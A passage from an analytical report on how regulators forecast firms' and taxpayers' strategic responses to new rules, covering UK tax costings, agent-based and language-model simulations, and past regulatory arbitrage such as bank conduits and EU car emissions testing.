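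Officials had greatly underestimated how many homes companies held and what they were worth. They had also expected more owners to take their homes out of the companies to escape the charge. Officials may have missed so many of the homes because HMRC had good data on property sales, but a home isn't sold when a buyer purchases the company that owns it. Some owners may have kept their homes in companies because they thought privacy was worth £15,000 a year, which is 0.75% of the value of a £2 million home.

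A forecaster who had learned from the Swiss case to expect more avoidance everywhere would have made this estimate even worse. The behavioural reduction is also a poor guide to how accurate a costing will be:

| Measure | Reduction for behaviour | Expected yield | Estimate in January 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss agreement | About 55% | £5.3 billion | £1.4 billion so far |
| Jersey, Guernsey and Isle of Man | About 60% | £1.05 billion | £0.8 billion |
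| False self-employment | About 35% | £2.2 billion | £1.9 billion |
| Disguised remuneration | About 55% | £3.8 billion | £3.9 billion |

Disguised remuneration is pay that employers route through trusts or other intermediaries to avoid income tax and national insurance, the British payroll tax. Officials made the same 55% reduction as for Switzerland, and this time the total was almost exactly right. HMRC knew much more about the people involved, because its compliance teams had built a database of such trusts. Even so, there were more users than officials had assumed. Since the total was still close, they had probably overestimated something else, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

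Counting how many costings were close can hide a very large loss. The tax on homes raised about £630 million more than expected, but the Swiss agreement fell short by more than five times that amount. That shortfall left total revenue from the 22 measures in the OBR's 2014 review well below expectations, although more of the other measures beat their estimates than missed them.

### What the OBR has checked since

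British governments have continued to rely on measures like these. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, counts about 65 new compliance and debt measures since the start of 2024. Officials expect them to reduce the tax gap by about £8 billion in 2029–30. The tax gap is the difference between the tax people and firms should pay in theory and what HMRC collects. In 2024–25 it was £59 billion, or 6.4% of what they should have paid.

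With so many measures, each costing can look reasonable while the total is too high, for example because two measures count the same unpaid tax. The OBR's *Estimating the yield from tax compliance policies*, from October 2025, describes a new check in which forecasters project the tax gap with all the measures included and ask whether its path looks plausible. Measures announced since March 2023 were supposed to lower the gap by 0.4 percentage points by 2029–30, but the gap had been flat since 2017–18, which made the OBR more doubtful that it would fall as planned.

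The check should catch serious over-optimism, but it can't show whether any particular measure worked. HMRC's estimates of the tax gap are also too uncertain to show small effects. HMRC had just raised its figure for 2022–23 by 0.8 percentage points, twice the reduction the measures were meant to achieve. The article also cautions that only about 12% of the money from measures that collect overdue tax reduces the gap, because HMRC would have collected the rest later anyway.

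The OBR now lowers many compliance estimates for "optimism bias" as well as attrition, and slow recruitment shows why. In November 2025, TaxWatch's *New £2.6bn tax compliance crackdown* (2025) reported that only 26 of 6,700 promised compliance and debt staff were in post. The October 2026 budget included money to speed up recruitment. Officials had known since the OBR's 2014 review that compliance measures tend to deliver late.

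The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (June 2026) does not replace the measure-by-measure review of 2016, because it compares forecasts with receipts for whole taxes. If a new measure raises more or less than its costing, the OBR puts the difference in a general category along with faults in the forecasting models. The report gives one example of officials correcting an elasticity. Tobacco receipts had been lower than forecast, so the OBR now assumes that people who roll their own cigarettes respond more strongly to prices. The report also found that windfall taxes on energy producers raised much less than first expected, mainly because energy prices fell rather than because of behaviour.

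The hardest costings now are often those that depend on a few rich taxpayers. Uhlig's *OBR chair warns half of Budget tax revenues 'are quite uncertain'* reports that, after the autumn 2024 budget, the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, told MPs that about half the revenue from its tax rises was "quite uncertain" because it depended on how a relatively small number of people responded. When 1,000 companies each chose between two tax schemes at random, a forecaster could predict the total well because individual surprises mostly cancelled out. They cancel out much less when a few people account for most of the money. A measure in the October 2026 budget restricts the tax immunity of foreign governments' investment funds. The OBR rates its yield of about £0.7 billion a year as highly uncertain, because it lacks data on the funds and doesn't know how far they will rearrange their assets.

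### A model that passed its test

Officials commit to a costing before the measure takes effect, so in principle it is an out-of-sample test, which checks a model against events that nobody used to build it. But officials seldom find out what would have happened without the measure. From 1997, Mexico's anti-poverty programme PROGRESA paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The government chose at random which villages would get the money first, so the villages still waiting provided the missing comparison.

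Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, built a structural model of how parents decide whether to have another child and whether to send their children to school or to work. They estimated it without data on families who had received the payments, then used it to predict the programme's effects. The predictions were fairly close to the difference between the two groups of villages in the experiment.

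Because children's wages differed from place to place, they could predict how families would respond to a payment that none in their data had received. Suppose a child can earn 300 pesos a month, and the programme offers 100 pesos for attending school. The family then gives up only 200 pesos by choosing school. A family with 100 pesos more of other income, in a village where children earn 200, faces the same choice without the programme. The behaviour of families like the second can therefore be used to predict how the first will respond. Lucas recommended this remedy of modelling the choice and then changing its terms.

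Behaviour was much easier to predict in this setting than in tax avoidance. The payment changed the terms of a choice that families were already making, so the action set was nearly complete before the programme began. The old data also contained a good substitute for the new payment, whereas in the levy example no firm had ever had a reason to split a site. Parents had no tax advisers, and they would have struggled to relabel a working child as a pupil because schools recorded attendance. A tax authority could copy the test by introducing a rule first in randomly chosen regions, but firms that can move profits between regions would spoil the comparison.

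## Simulated populations, from programmed agents to language models

Officials usually sum up a population's response to a rule in a single number, such as an elasticity or an attrition rate. The number doesn't show how the response arises, such as how a tax scheme spreads from firm to firm. An agent-based model represents each firm or person separately and lets them react to the rule and to each other. Social scientists have built such models since the 1970s, and since 2023 many have used language models as the agents.

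### How an agent-based model works

Return to the levy of $100 a year on each of 100 large sites. Suppose that any firm can escape it by splitting its site, that splitting costs almost nothing, and that only one firm has thought of it so far. To simulate what happens next, a modeller:

1. gives each firm a state, here whether it has split its site;
2. decides which firms talk to each other;
3. writes a rule for behaviour, for example that each firm that has split tells two firms that hadn't heard, and they split the next year;
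4. writes a rule for the surroundings, here that the tax office collects $100 from every firm that has not split;
5. runs both rules year after year and adds up the results.

In slightly simplified notation, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, write the two rules as

$$s_i(t+1) = f\big(s_i(t),\, m_i(t),\, e(t),\, \theta\big), \qquad e(t+1) = g\big(s(t),\, e(t),\, \theta\big)$$

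Here $s_i$ is the state of agent $i$, $m_i$ is what it learns from the agents it meets, $e$ is the environment, and $\theta$ contains the parameters, such as how many firms each one tells. In most models $f$ and $g$ also involve chance. The levy example gives:

| Year | Firms that have split | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $9,900 |
| 2 | 3 | $9,700 |
| 3 | 9 | $9,100 |
| 4 | 27 | $7,300 |
| 5 | 81 | $1,900 |
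| 6 | 100 | $0 |

The levy stays at $100 throughout, so an elasticity would predict no change. An official who looked only at the first three years would see revenue fall by 2% and then 6%, and might not worry.

Firms may also wait for others to split before doing so themselves. Suppose the first firm splits whatever the others do, the second splits once one other firm has, the third once two have, and so on up to the hundredth. All 100 end up splitting. Now make the second firm slightly more cautious, so that it too waits for two others. The first firm splits, nobody follows, and the government loses $100 a year instead of $10,000. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter made the same point about riots in 1978.) The two populations are almost identical on average, so a forecaster who knew only the averages could not tell which outcome to expect. An agent-based model can show that both are possible,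 but to predict which one will happen, the modeller would have to know how cautious the second firm is.

### Many models fit the same past

Modellers usually choose $\theta$ by trying values until the model's output matches the historical record, a process they call calibration. The trouble is that very different settings can match the same record. Suppose half of the 100 firms have split their sites and the number has settled. In one version of the model, every firm knows the trick, and splitting costs between $0 and $200, evenly spread. In another, only half the firms know it, and splitting costs between $0 and $100. This is how many firms split in each version:

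| | All know, cost $0–$200 | Half know, cost $0–$100 |
|---|---|---|
| Levy of $100 (the past) | 50 | 50 |
| Levy rises to $150 | 75 | 50 |
| Levy stays at $100, but an adviser advertises the trick to everyone | 50 | 100 |

Both versions fit the past perfectly, but the first predicts that a levy of $150 would raise $3,750, and the second predicts $7,500. More years of records with the levy at $100 can't distinguish between them, but asking the other 50 firms whether they had heard of splitting could.

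This problem is worse in real models, which have many more parameters. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) recall the mathematician John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with a fifth. They also describe a replication crisis in the field, in which researchers could almost never reproduce published models and some findings turned out to be software bugs.

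Chopra and colleagues suggest that calibrated models are well placed to address the Lucas critique, because modellers can use them to explore policies that nobody has tried. This is true only if calibration has selected the right version of the model, which a good fit to past data doesn't establish.

### Nasdaq's switch to cents

A much better test is a forecast made before the rule changes. In the late 1990s a company called BiosGroup built an agent-based model of the Nasdaq stock market to study a planned cut in the "tick", the smallest allowed step between prices. In March 2001 Nasdaq began reducing the tick from a sixteenth of a dollar (6.25 cents) to one cent.

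*An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes the model, in which investors and dealers trade a single stock. Investors receive a noisy signal of its true value, and dealers post the prices at which they will buy and sell. The modellers inferred some of the dealers' strategies from Nasdaq's own records, which identified the dealer behind each trade. Other dealers learned by trial and error, so the model could include strategies nobody had yet used in the real market.

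One of the team's concerns was "parasitic" trading. Suppose a dealer offers to buy at $20. Another trader, the parasite, can get ahead of the dealer by bidding one tick more, which means paying an extra 6.25 cents a share with the old tick but only 1 cent with the new one. The parasite obeys the rule that the best price trades first, but relies on the dealer to work out roughly what the stock is worth. In the simulation, parasites did more to pull the market price away from the stock's true value as the tick got smaller.

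Darley and Outkin (2007), in *Validation*, compared the team's predictions with what followed. Outkin later summarised the results:

| Prediction | What followed |
|---|---|
| Prices will reflect true value less well | Strong but indirect evidence for this |
| The effect on investors' wealth may be ambiguous | Not all types of investor gained |
| Dealers' strategies will change abruptly | They did |
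| Gaps between buying and selling prices may cluster more at certain values | Nasdaq found clustering in quotes |
| Parasitic strategies may become more effective | More traders stepped in ahead of customers' orders |
| Volume will rise, by anything from 15% to 600% | Not on the list of confirmed predictions |

In the slides *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction*, Outkin (2019) counts five of six predictions as correct. The incorrect one is presumably the prediction about trading volume. This is a good record, but Outkin was assessing his own work, and several of the predictions would have been hard to get wrong. Predicting an "ambiguous" effect that "may" occur rules out very little. The team had also seen dealers change strategy abruptly when Nasdaq cut the tick size from an eighth to a sixteenth of a dollar in 1997.

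The prediction about parasites is more impressive because it correctly gave the direction of a strategic response before the rule changed. But the modellers had thought of the strategy themselves and varied the number of parasites between runs, so the model showed that a known trick would pay better under the new rule, but not how many traders would use it.

Outkin acknowledges that such a model can miss some of the ways traders respond to a rule change. They may leave the market, look for profits across several markets instead of one, lobby the regulator, or set up new trading venues. A simulation of one stock on one market can't show most of this. The simulation also depended on records that outsiders rarely get. To copy the method for the city's data-centre ordinance, a drafter would need to know how each company had responded to earlier rules.

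Derek Bunn and Fernando Oliveira applied a similar approach to electricity. They simulated the new market in England and Wales, plant by plant, before it replaced the central power pool in March 2001. The simulated generators and suppliers traded ahead of time and then in a balancing market, which the grid operator uses to match supply and demand at the last minute. The simulation gave an early picture of prices and bidding strategies under the new rules, but it is harder to check than the Nasdaq forecast. New power stations and the break-up of the largest generators were also pushing prices down, so a fall in prices could not show that the model had predicted the bidding correctly.

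### Learning agents that gamed a tax

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, went further and let all the agents learn their behaviour from scratch. Four or ten agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Some earn much more per house than others. A simulated government, the planner, sets tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shares out the revenue equally. Both learn by reinforcement learning, the agents to increase their own well-being and the planner to increase everybody's.

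The high-earning agents learned to avoid tax, though nobody had programmed them to, by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Suppose the tax takes 50% of the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% of anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, but one that earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays only 60. If the two rates were swapped, earning everything in one year would raise the total tax from 20 coins to 60.

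The results fit this logic. An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports the gaming under schedules with lower rates at the top, but Zheng and colleagues did not see it under a progressive schedule based on US federal tax. Real taxpayers have done something similar, such as the British directors who paid themselves early to escape the 50% rate.

In the simulation, raising the tax on a high bracket that only the most skilled builder reached also lowered the incomes of the two least skilled agents, because the builder bought less wood and stone from them. A standard elasticity leaves out this effect. An elasticity estimated from the agents' tax records came to about 0.87, but Emmanuel Saez's standard formula for optimal taxes produced the best results in this economy when the researchers assumed an elasticity of about 3. The planner's schedule did better still, by 8% on one measure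 of welfare with four agents.

Zheng and colleagues write that their approach "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the agents adapt to each new policy. This is fair for responses the agents can make, such as changing when and how much they work, but they can't form a company, hide income or move abroad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the planner's schedule ranks first only if people have no responses beyond those modelled. The agents' preferences are also assumptions, so real people facing the same choices might respond differently. Zheng and colleagues say the results are not ready to use as real policy.

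The more recent *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates 80 firms that learn which of seven strategies pays best under a safety limit. The strategies range from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it, and one is to use an explicit loophole. Making the rule clearer and machine-readable increased the share of firms just inside the limit from 37% to 41%, and harm to consumers rose. But the share using the loophole fell from 14.5% to 11.4%. Randomly varying audits and adding checks on actual harm reduced both the harm and the share of firms just inside the limit, although loophole use rose slightly, to 12.6%.

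These figures, which the paper presents as synthetic, show how closing off one kind of gaming can make another more attractive. They don't estimate how many real firms would switch. The modeller set the cost of the loophole at about a third of the cost of ordinary compliance, and a different cost would give a different share. So even with a model built to study gaming, someone still has to find the loophole and measure what it costs to use.

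### The LLM Economist and its votes

Language-model agents seem to solve part of this problem because they can propose actions in ordinary language, if the simulation's design allows it. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates up to 100 workers with a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each worker has an earning power drawn from US census data and a written persona, such as a 32-year-old start-up founder who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. Another instance of the model acts as planner. It proposes tax rates, waits for the workers to adjust, and then proposes new rates based on how welfare changed.

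In the main experiment, the planner's tax rates raised the simulation's measure of welfare by 93% over current US federal rates. A further search starting from the planner's solution found a schedule that raised it by 114%. However, a worker could lose about half its utility if the language model judged it dissatisfied with its taxes, so much of the improvement may come from personas who say they are content.

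In some runs the workers also vote each year on whether to keep or replace the planner. Karten and colleagues write that these votes mitigate the Lucas critique, because the rules can change along with the economy. But a vote only decides who writes the next rule. It doesn't help a forecaster predict how people will respond to that rule, which is the difficulty Lucas raised.

The simulated workers' behaviour comes from a utility formula that the researchers supplied and from prompts that, for example, tell a worker that its hours are too low and need to go up. Watching these workers under a hundred tax schedules would therefore reveal more about the formula and the prompts than about real people. This weakens a possible defence of the simulation, which is that frequent elections expose the workers to many different schedules and that Lucas's own remedy was to learn how behaviour varies with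 the rule.

The experiments don't test the claim either. With three workers, two of them kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped or drifted depending on who won. To test whether votes help with the Lucas critique, researchers would have to forecast the response to a new tax schedule with and without them and compare the errors. The design does address the critique, at least inside the simulation, by having workers readjust after each tax change, but they would do that without any votes.

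The workers' only economic choice is how many hours to work, from 0 to 100 a week. A real start-up founder might take income as dividends, delay a bonus or register the company elsewhere. The language model's training text may well describe these options, but the simulated founder can't use them. The model has a narrower choice than the agents of the AI Economist, which could move income between years.

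### PolicyCast

Few researchers have checked simulated policy debates against what happened afterwards. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) did so in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, using PolicyCast, a dataset of 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. A model reads a policy and evidence meant to date from before the decision. It predicts whether the policy will pass, which groups it will affect, and whether each group will benefit or suffer.

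For 153 policies, the researchers asked three language models to predict benefit or harm to 34 kinds of stakeholder, such as chipmakers and AI labs. They compared a single prompt covering all 34 with separate agents that each played one stakeholder. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights benefit and harm equally, the single prompt scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher with all three models, probably because one prompt lets the model compare the groups. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own changed the score by 0.02 at most.

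Longer conversations did not consistently improve scores. After 20 rounds on 20 policies, agents that sent each other targeted messages scored 0.09 lower than agents that had never talked. Scores for agents that debated stayed about the same, mainly because those agents almost never changed their positions.

Le and colleagues also examined why simulated parties accept each other's proposals. They took 121 cases in which an agent had accepted one, returned the agent to the same starting point, and varied what it saw:

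| What the agent saw | Share that took the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The partner's full pitch | 35.5% |
| The action named as an option, with no argument | 40.5% |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so arguing for an action apparently added nothing beyond naming it. All 121 cases were proposals that had succeeded once, which probably makes naming an action look more effective than it usually is.

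Even so, this is a serious problem for forecasting gaming. Suppose a city simulates how companies will respond to its data-centre ordinance. Perhaps 40% of the simulated companies split their sites if the prompt mentions subsidiaries as an option, and 6% do if it doesn't. The ordinance is the same in both cases, so the forecast depends on what the modeller thought to mention. An incomplete action set therefore still strongly biases free-text agents, though it no longer strictly limits what they can do.

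The wording of instructions also affected alliances. In a simulation of US chip export controls, none of 77 proposed coalitions linked American and Chinese parties. When the instructions included a request for a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 proposed coalitions did.

PolicyCast is a useful check on policy forecasting in general, but it doesn't measure gaming. A model can correctly predict that a rule will hurt chipmakers without predicting how they will get round it. Another language model also produced the reference answers for the 34 stakeholder groups by labelling expert analyses. A high score therefore means agreement with analysts, who may have missed the same loopholes as the drafters. The main models tested, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, are far behind the best current models.

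### How well simulated people predict real ones

Most studies of simulated populations have been less careful. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies and found that 15 relied only on subjective judgements of plausibility, such as whether the agents' behaviour looked human. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) argues that many projects confuse a believable agent with a valid simulation. For example, an agent can talk like a finance director while the simulated industry responds to a tax in a way no real industry would.

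The best evidence for simulated people comes from experiments. According to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), forecasts by GPT-4-type models correlate strongly with the real effects in many social-science experiments. Some of those experiments took place after the model's training ended, so memorization can't explain all of the success. Other researchers gave agents instructions based on social-science theory and tuned them on related data. The agents then predicted how people would play strategic games that were new to the agents, often better than simple game theory did.

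The strongest evidence against these simulations concerns the usual way of checking them, which is to see how realistic their answers are. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li, 2026) used three language models to simulate an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The realism of the simulated answers was only weakly related to how accurately they reproduced the effect of the treatment. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers could make the estimated effect less accurate. Two more experiments, with 20,785 participants, showed the same pattern.

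Suppose 50% of firms register on time, and a reminder letter raises that to 55%. One simulation gives 50% both with and without the letter. Another gives 30% without it and 35% with it. The first looks far more realistic, but only the second gets the effect of the letter right, which is what an official deciding whether to send letters needs to know.

These findings are compatible because forecasting an experiment's result is a different task from playing its participants. The forecasting studies more directly support using models for the first. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) concludes that simulated participants often respond in the right direction, which makes them useful for screening ideas, but that researchers still need human data to estimate how large an effect is. Simulated people may therefore help more with finding ways to game a rule than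 with estimating how much gaming would occur.

Fewer studies test these simulations against real behaviour outside experiments. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, used ten personas to predict how people in the United Arab Emirates would move around during the COVID-19 pandemic. They calibrated the model on earlier data and tested it on dates from October 2021 onwards. Its average error was 20.7% lower than that of a standard statistical method.

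That average hides a lot. The table gives the typical error for each kind of place, where lower is better:

| | Statistical method | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Public transport | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |

The simulated people did worse than the statistical method in three of the six categories. Without the workplace category, where the statistical method failed badly, their average error would have been about 18% higher than the method's. The test also covered only ten dates, and the language model's training text probably included accounts of how people behaved at the time.

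Another approach is to let a language model make only the decisions that are hard to program. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) does this in a simulation of bank runs. Ordinary code determines how a bank pays out withdrawals and sells assets to raise cash, while a language model plays the depositors, who decide whether to withdraw and can post messages that others read. Rajan and Ruaño first checked the language model's choices against a laboratory experiment with people. They then simulated the American banking crisis that began in March 2023, using Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a regional bank for comparison. The simulation reproduced the order of the real failures.

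Checking the agents separately from the whole model is good practice, because errors in the two can otherwise cancel out. But the researchers already knew which banks had failed and used data from the crisis to set up the simulation. They call it a proof of concept, not a calibrated forecast. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of economic simulations, still found few systems with validated mechanisms that stay aligned with real data.

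### From survey respondents to firms with lawyers

Nearly all the evidence on fidelity is about individuals who answer questions, play short games or go about their day. Success there may not carry over to a company with a legal department, which doesn't act on the first idea that comes to mind. Suppose each idea for responding to a rule has a 1% chance of being the subsidiary trick. A modeller who asks a simulated company once will see the trick 1% of the time. A real company whose advisers come up with 300 ideas will find it about 95% of the time, and will use whichever idea is most profitable. An accurate simulation of a typical first response would therefore badly underestimate gaming.

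A modeller can fix part of this by making the simulated firm search for plans that raise its score, as the player in SocioHack did when it wrote one plan after another. The simulation may then overstate gaming, because a program that always takes the highest-scoring plan leaves out the reasons that many real firms hold back, such as nervous lenders, a cautious board or fear of bad publicity.

The role a modeller assigns also matters. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had language models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of them, the selfish option was each player's best choice if the others also chose it. In one of these 12, polluting production was seven times as profitable as usual and clean production was impossible.

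When the players had written personas, they almost never all chose the selfish option, even when shown a full table of payoffs. Removing the personas and showing the payoffs raised the rate of unanimous selfish choices to between 65% and 90% for two of the four models, both from the Qwen family. The other two models never reached that range.

This suggests that a simulated industrialist may behave much better than its incentives warrant. The evidence is inconclusive because the outcome counts only if all four players choose selfishly, so an activist who insisted on campaigning would prevent it whatever the industrialist did. The models were also small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a stronger model might respond more to the payoffs. Even so, a drafter who asks a language model to "be a responsible energy company" learns very little from seeing no gaming.

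General biases in how models make choices could also matter for firms. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, report that language models tend to mind losses less than people do and to discount the future more heavily. Splitting a site costs money now but saves the levy for years. An agent that discounted those savings too heavily would split too rarely, while one that didn't fear losing a court case would split too often. The two biases might roughly cancel out under one rule but not under another. The evidence comes from older models, so newer ones may have different biases.

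Firms are in one respect easier to predict than people, because their aims are usually simpler and they employ specialists to pursue them consistently. If a modeller knows what each option costs and earns, even a simple programmed agent may predict most firms' choices well. Language models could then suggest the options, which they seem better at, and the programmed agents could work out how many firms would take each one.

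Figures for the costs would still have to come from sources such as tax advisers or records of earlier schemes. Errors also matter more with firms. In a survey of thousands of people, many predictions about individuals can be wrong and the overall result still accurate, as long as the errors cancel out. But just 21 listed companies claimed $6.5 billion between them for black liquor, and a simulation that misjudged the largest claimant, International Paper, would have been wrong by up to $2.1 billion.

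## Regulatory arbitrage that designers missed or underestimated

Nobody has simulated firms well enough to say how often they would game a new rule, but past rules give some idea of what a forecaster has to get right. Five past rules, on bank capital, car emissions, carbon credits, computer chips and American taxes, drew strategic responses that their designers missed or underestimated.

Designers go wrong in three ways, which I'll call "missed", "wrongly sized" and "predicted". In missed cases, nobody involved has thought of the strategy, as with black liquor, or with the insurers who looked for cheap patients within a diagnosis after Medicare Advantage changed its formula. In wrongly sized cases, the designers know the strategy but misjudge its size, as British officials did with the UK–Swiss agreement. In predicted cases, someone predicts the response, and the rule goes ahead anyway. A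 better search for loopholes helps only in missed cases.

### Bank conduits

Banks must fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, so that owners take losses before depositors do. Under the Basel I agreement of 1988, $100 of ordinary business loans required $8 of capital. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) describes how banks avoided most of this requirement before the financial crisis.

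A bank would set up a separate company, called a conduit, to buy mortgages and other assets that took three to five years to pay off. The conduit raised the money by selling debt, mostly due within 30 days, and kept selling new debt to repay the old. Its investors wanted safety, so the bank promised to buy back the debt if the conduit couldn't repay it.

The capital requirement depended on how the bank worded that promise. If the bank had to pay no matter what happened to the assets, regulators called it a credit guarantee and required the full $8. If the bank had to pay only while the assets were not in default, they called it a liquidity guarantee, and before 2004 American banks needed no capital for it. Banks defined default by a slow-moving measure, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. The conduit's debt almost always fell due before the assets counted as in default,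 so a liquidity guarantee covered nearly the same losses as a credit guarantee.

The rating agency Moody's publicly described the strategy in 2003, explaining in a guide that a conduit let a bank finance its customers without holding more capital. American accounting standard-setters had already begun reviewing such vehicles, because the energy company Enron had used similar ones to hide its debts before it collapsed in 2001. They decided that banks should count conduits on their balance sheets. But in July 2004 the bank regulators exempted conduit assets from the usual capital requirement. They required capital on only 10% of the amount that a liquidity guarantee covered, or 80 cents per $100 of loans.

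American banks also faced a simpler rule, a minimum ratio of capital to total assets. The accounting rules let a bank leave a conduit out of total assets if someone else bore its "expected loss", the average loss based on past default rates. One estimate put this at about 0.1% of the conduit's assets. A bank with a $10 billion conduit could therefore sell about $10 million of notes that bore the expected loss, and keep nearly all the risk of a severe downturn.

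Conduit debt stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, then doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. The timing alone is weak evidence, since all kinds of lending grew in those years, but Acharya and colleagues also found that banks with less equity relative to their assets sponsored more conduits with liquidity guarantees. These banks did not sponsor more conduits with credit guarantees, which protected investors about as well but saved no capital. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for other assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

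In August 2007 investors stopped renewing the debt. Investors with liquidity guarantees got all their money back, and the banks took the losses. Acharya and colleagues estimated the banks' losses at between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

No regulator seems to have published a forecast of how much conduits would grow. But the 10% requirement was an implicit estimate, because it treated a liquidity guarantee as a tenth as risky as owning the assets. The true figure was close to 100%, so I class this case as underestimated. A list of loopholes would have told regulators little they didn't already know in 2004. It would have been more useful to take some real guarantees, simulate a slow rise in missed payments, and count how often the bank avoided paying.

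Regulators fixed the rule in stages. Under the simpler version of the next agreement, Basel II, banks had to hold capital against liquidity guarantees, but only 20% of the normal amount. American regulators ended their exemption in January 2010.

### Banks' own risk models

Basel II also let banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and based their capital requirements on those estimates. This was meant to make capital reflect risk more closely than a flat 8% requirement did, but it also gave banks a reason to report low risks. On the agreement's standard settings, a €100 loan to a company with a 2% chance of defaulting within a year requires about €9.20 of capital. If the bank estimates the chance at 1%, the same loan requires only about €7.40.

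In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used records of individual loans from Germany, which phased in model-based regulation, and found that banks systematically underreported risk. In an earlier version of the study, the banks' estimated default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates.

Some of this could have been bad luck, since the new approach was introduced shortly before a financial crisis in which far more companies failed than expected. But the banks that gained more from underreporting did more of it, which bad luck would not explain. Large banks also gained at the expense of small ones. Behn and colleagues conclude that total credit risk rose, although the reform was meant to reduce it.

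Regulators had tested the reform in advance through "quantitative impact studies", in which banks applied the proposed formulas to loans they already held. This is close to a static estimate, and the banks supplied the risk figures themselves. Regulators clearly knew that a bank might understate the risk of its own loans, because they required supervisors to approve every model. Here too, they foresaw the strategy but greatly underestimated how much of it would get past the supervisors.

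The first draft of Basel III, written after the crisis, still relied on banks' models and made the rules even more complex. Behn and colleagues doubted that the added complexity would make the system more stable. The version agreed in 2017 limits how far a bank's own risk estimates can lower its capital requirement. The bank must hold at least 72.5% of the capital that the standard formulas would require.

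### Cars that did well in the laboratory

In 2007, the European Union announced limits on the average carbon emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. It passed them into law in 2009 and phased them in between 2012 and 2015. No manufacturer met its limit at the time of the announcement. If manufacturers had left their cars unchanged, they would have paid an average fine of €1,250 per car.

A manufacturer's compliance depended on a laboratory test in which a professional driver took a car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers. Manufacturers funded the companies that ran the tests. The lax procedure let manufacturers strip out optional equipment to save weight, tape over the seams, remove the side mirrors and over-inflate the tyres. They could also tune the engine specifically for the test speeds.

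*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compares the test results with real driving, using data from about 24 million fuel station visits by 266,000 Dutch drivers, most of whom had company cars. Models released between 1998 and 2006 burned 12% to 20% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. The gap then widened every year or so and reached almost 55% for models released in 2014. About 65% of the improvement in the official figures since the policy began was false.

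Reynaert and Sallee also tested other explanations, such as changes in traffic, the mix of models and the age of the cars. In their most cautious estimate, the gap still widened by about 34 percentage points. Any wasteful driving by people who don't pay for their own fuel could explain a wide gap more easily than a growing one.

There appears to have been no published forecast of how the gap between laboratory and road fuel consumption would change. A forecaster who knew its history might have added 15% to every test result. For a 2014 car rated at 3.8 litres per 100 km, this would have predicted 4.4 litres on the road, but the true figure was about 5.9. The correction would have worked well for almost a decade and failed just when governments began to base fines and taxes on the test. The designers had evidence that laboratory results were too low, but nobody allowed for manufacturers widening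 the gap on purpose. I class this as wrongly sized rather than missed, though someone who counts each test trick as a separate strategy might say the designers missed several.

Weak enforcement partly explains the gap. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017), a comparison of several countries by a clean-transport research group, found that the gap grew much less in the United States, where manufacturers faced penalties for misstating fuel economy. The EU had no central authority that could fine manufacturers or recall their cars. A simulation that included the tape and the tyres but was based on American enforcement would have forecast too little gaming in Europe.

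Car buyers may have gained from the gaming. Manufacturers avoided costlier changes to meet the limits and passed some of the savings on to buyers as lower prices. Some buyers chose the wrong car because they believed the official figures, but in Reynaert and Sallee's simulations this loss was about a tenth as large as the gain from lower prices. The main harm was to the climate. Regulators who rely on customer complaints to detect this kind of gaming may therefore be slow to find it.

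The EU introduced a more demanding laboratory test in 2017, and since 2021 new cars have recorded their fuel use on the road. The first results, which the European Commission published in 2024, showed that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more than their ratings. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their ratings, largely because owners charged them less often than the test assumed.

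### Paying factories to destroy their waste

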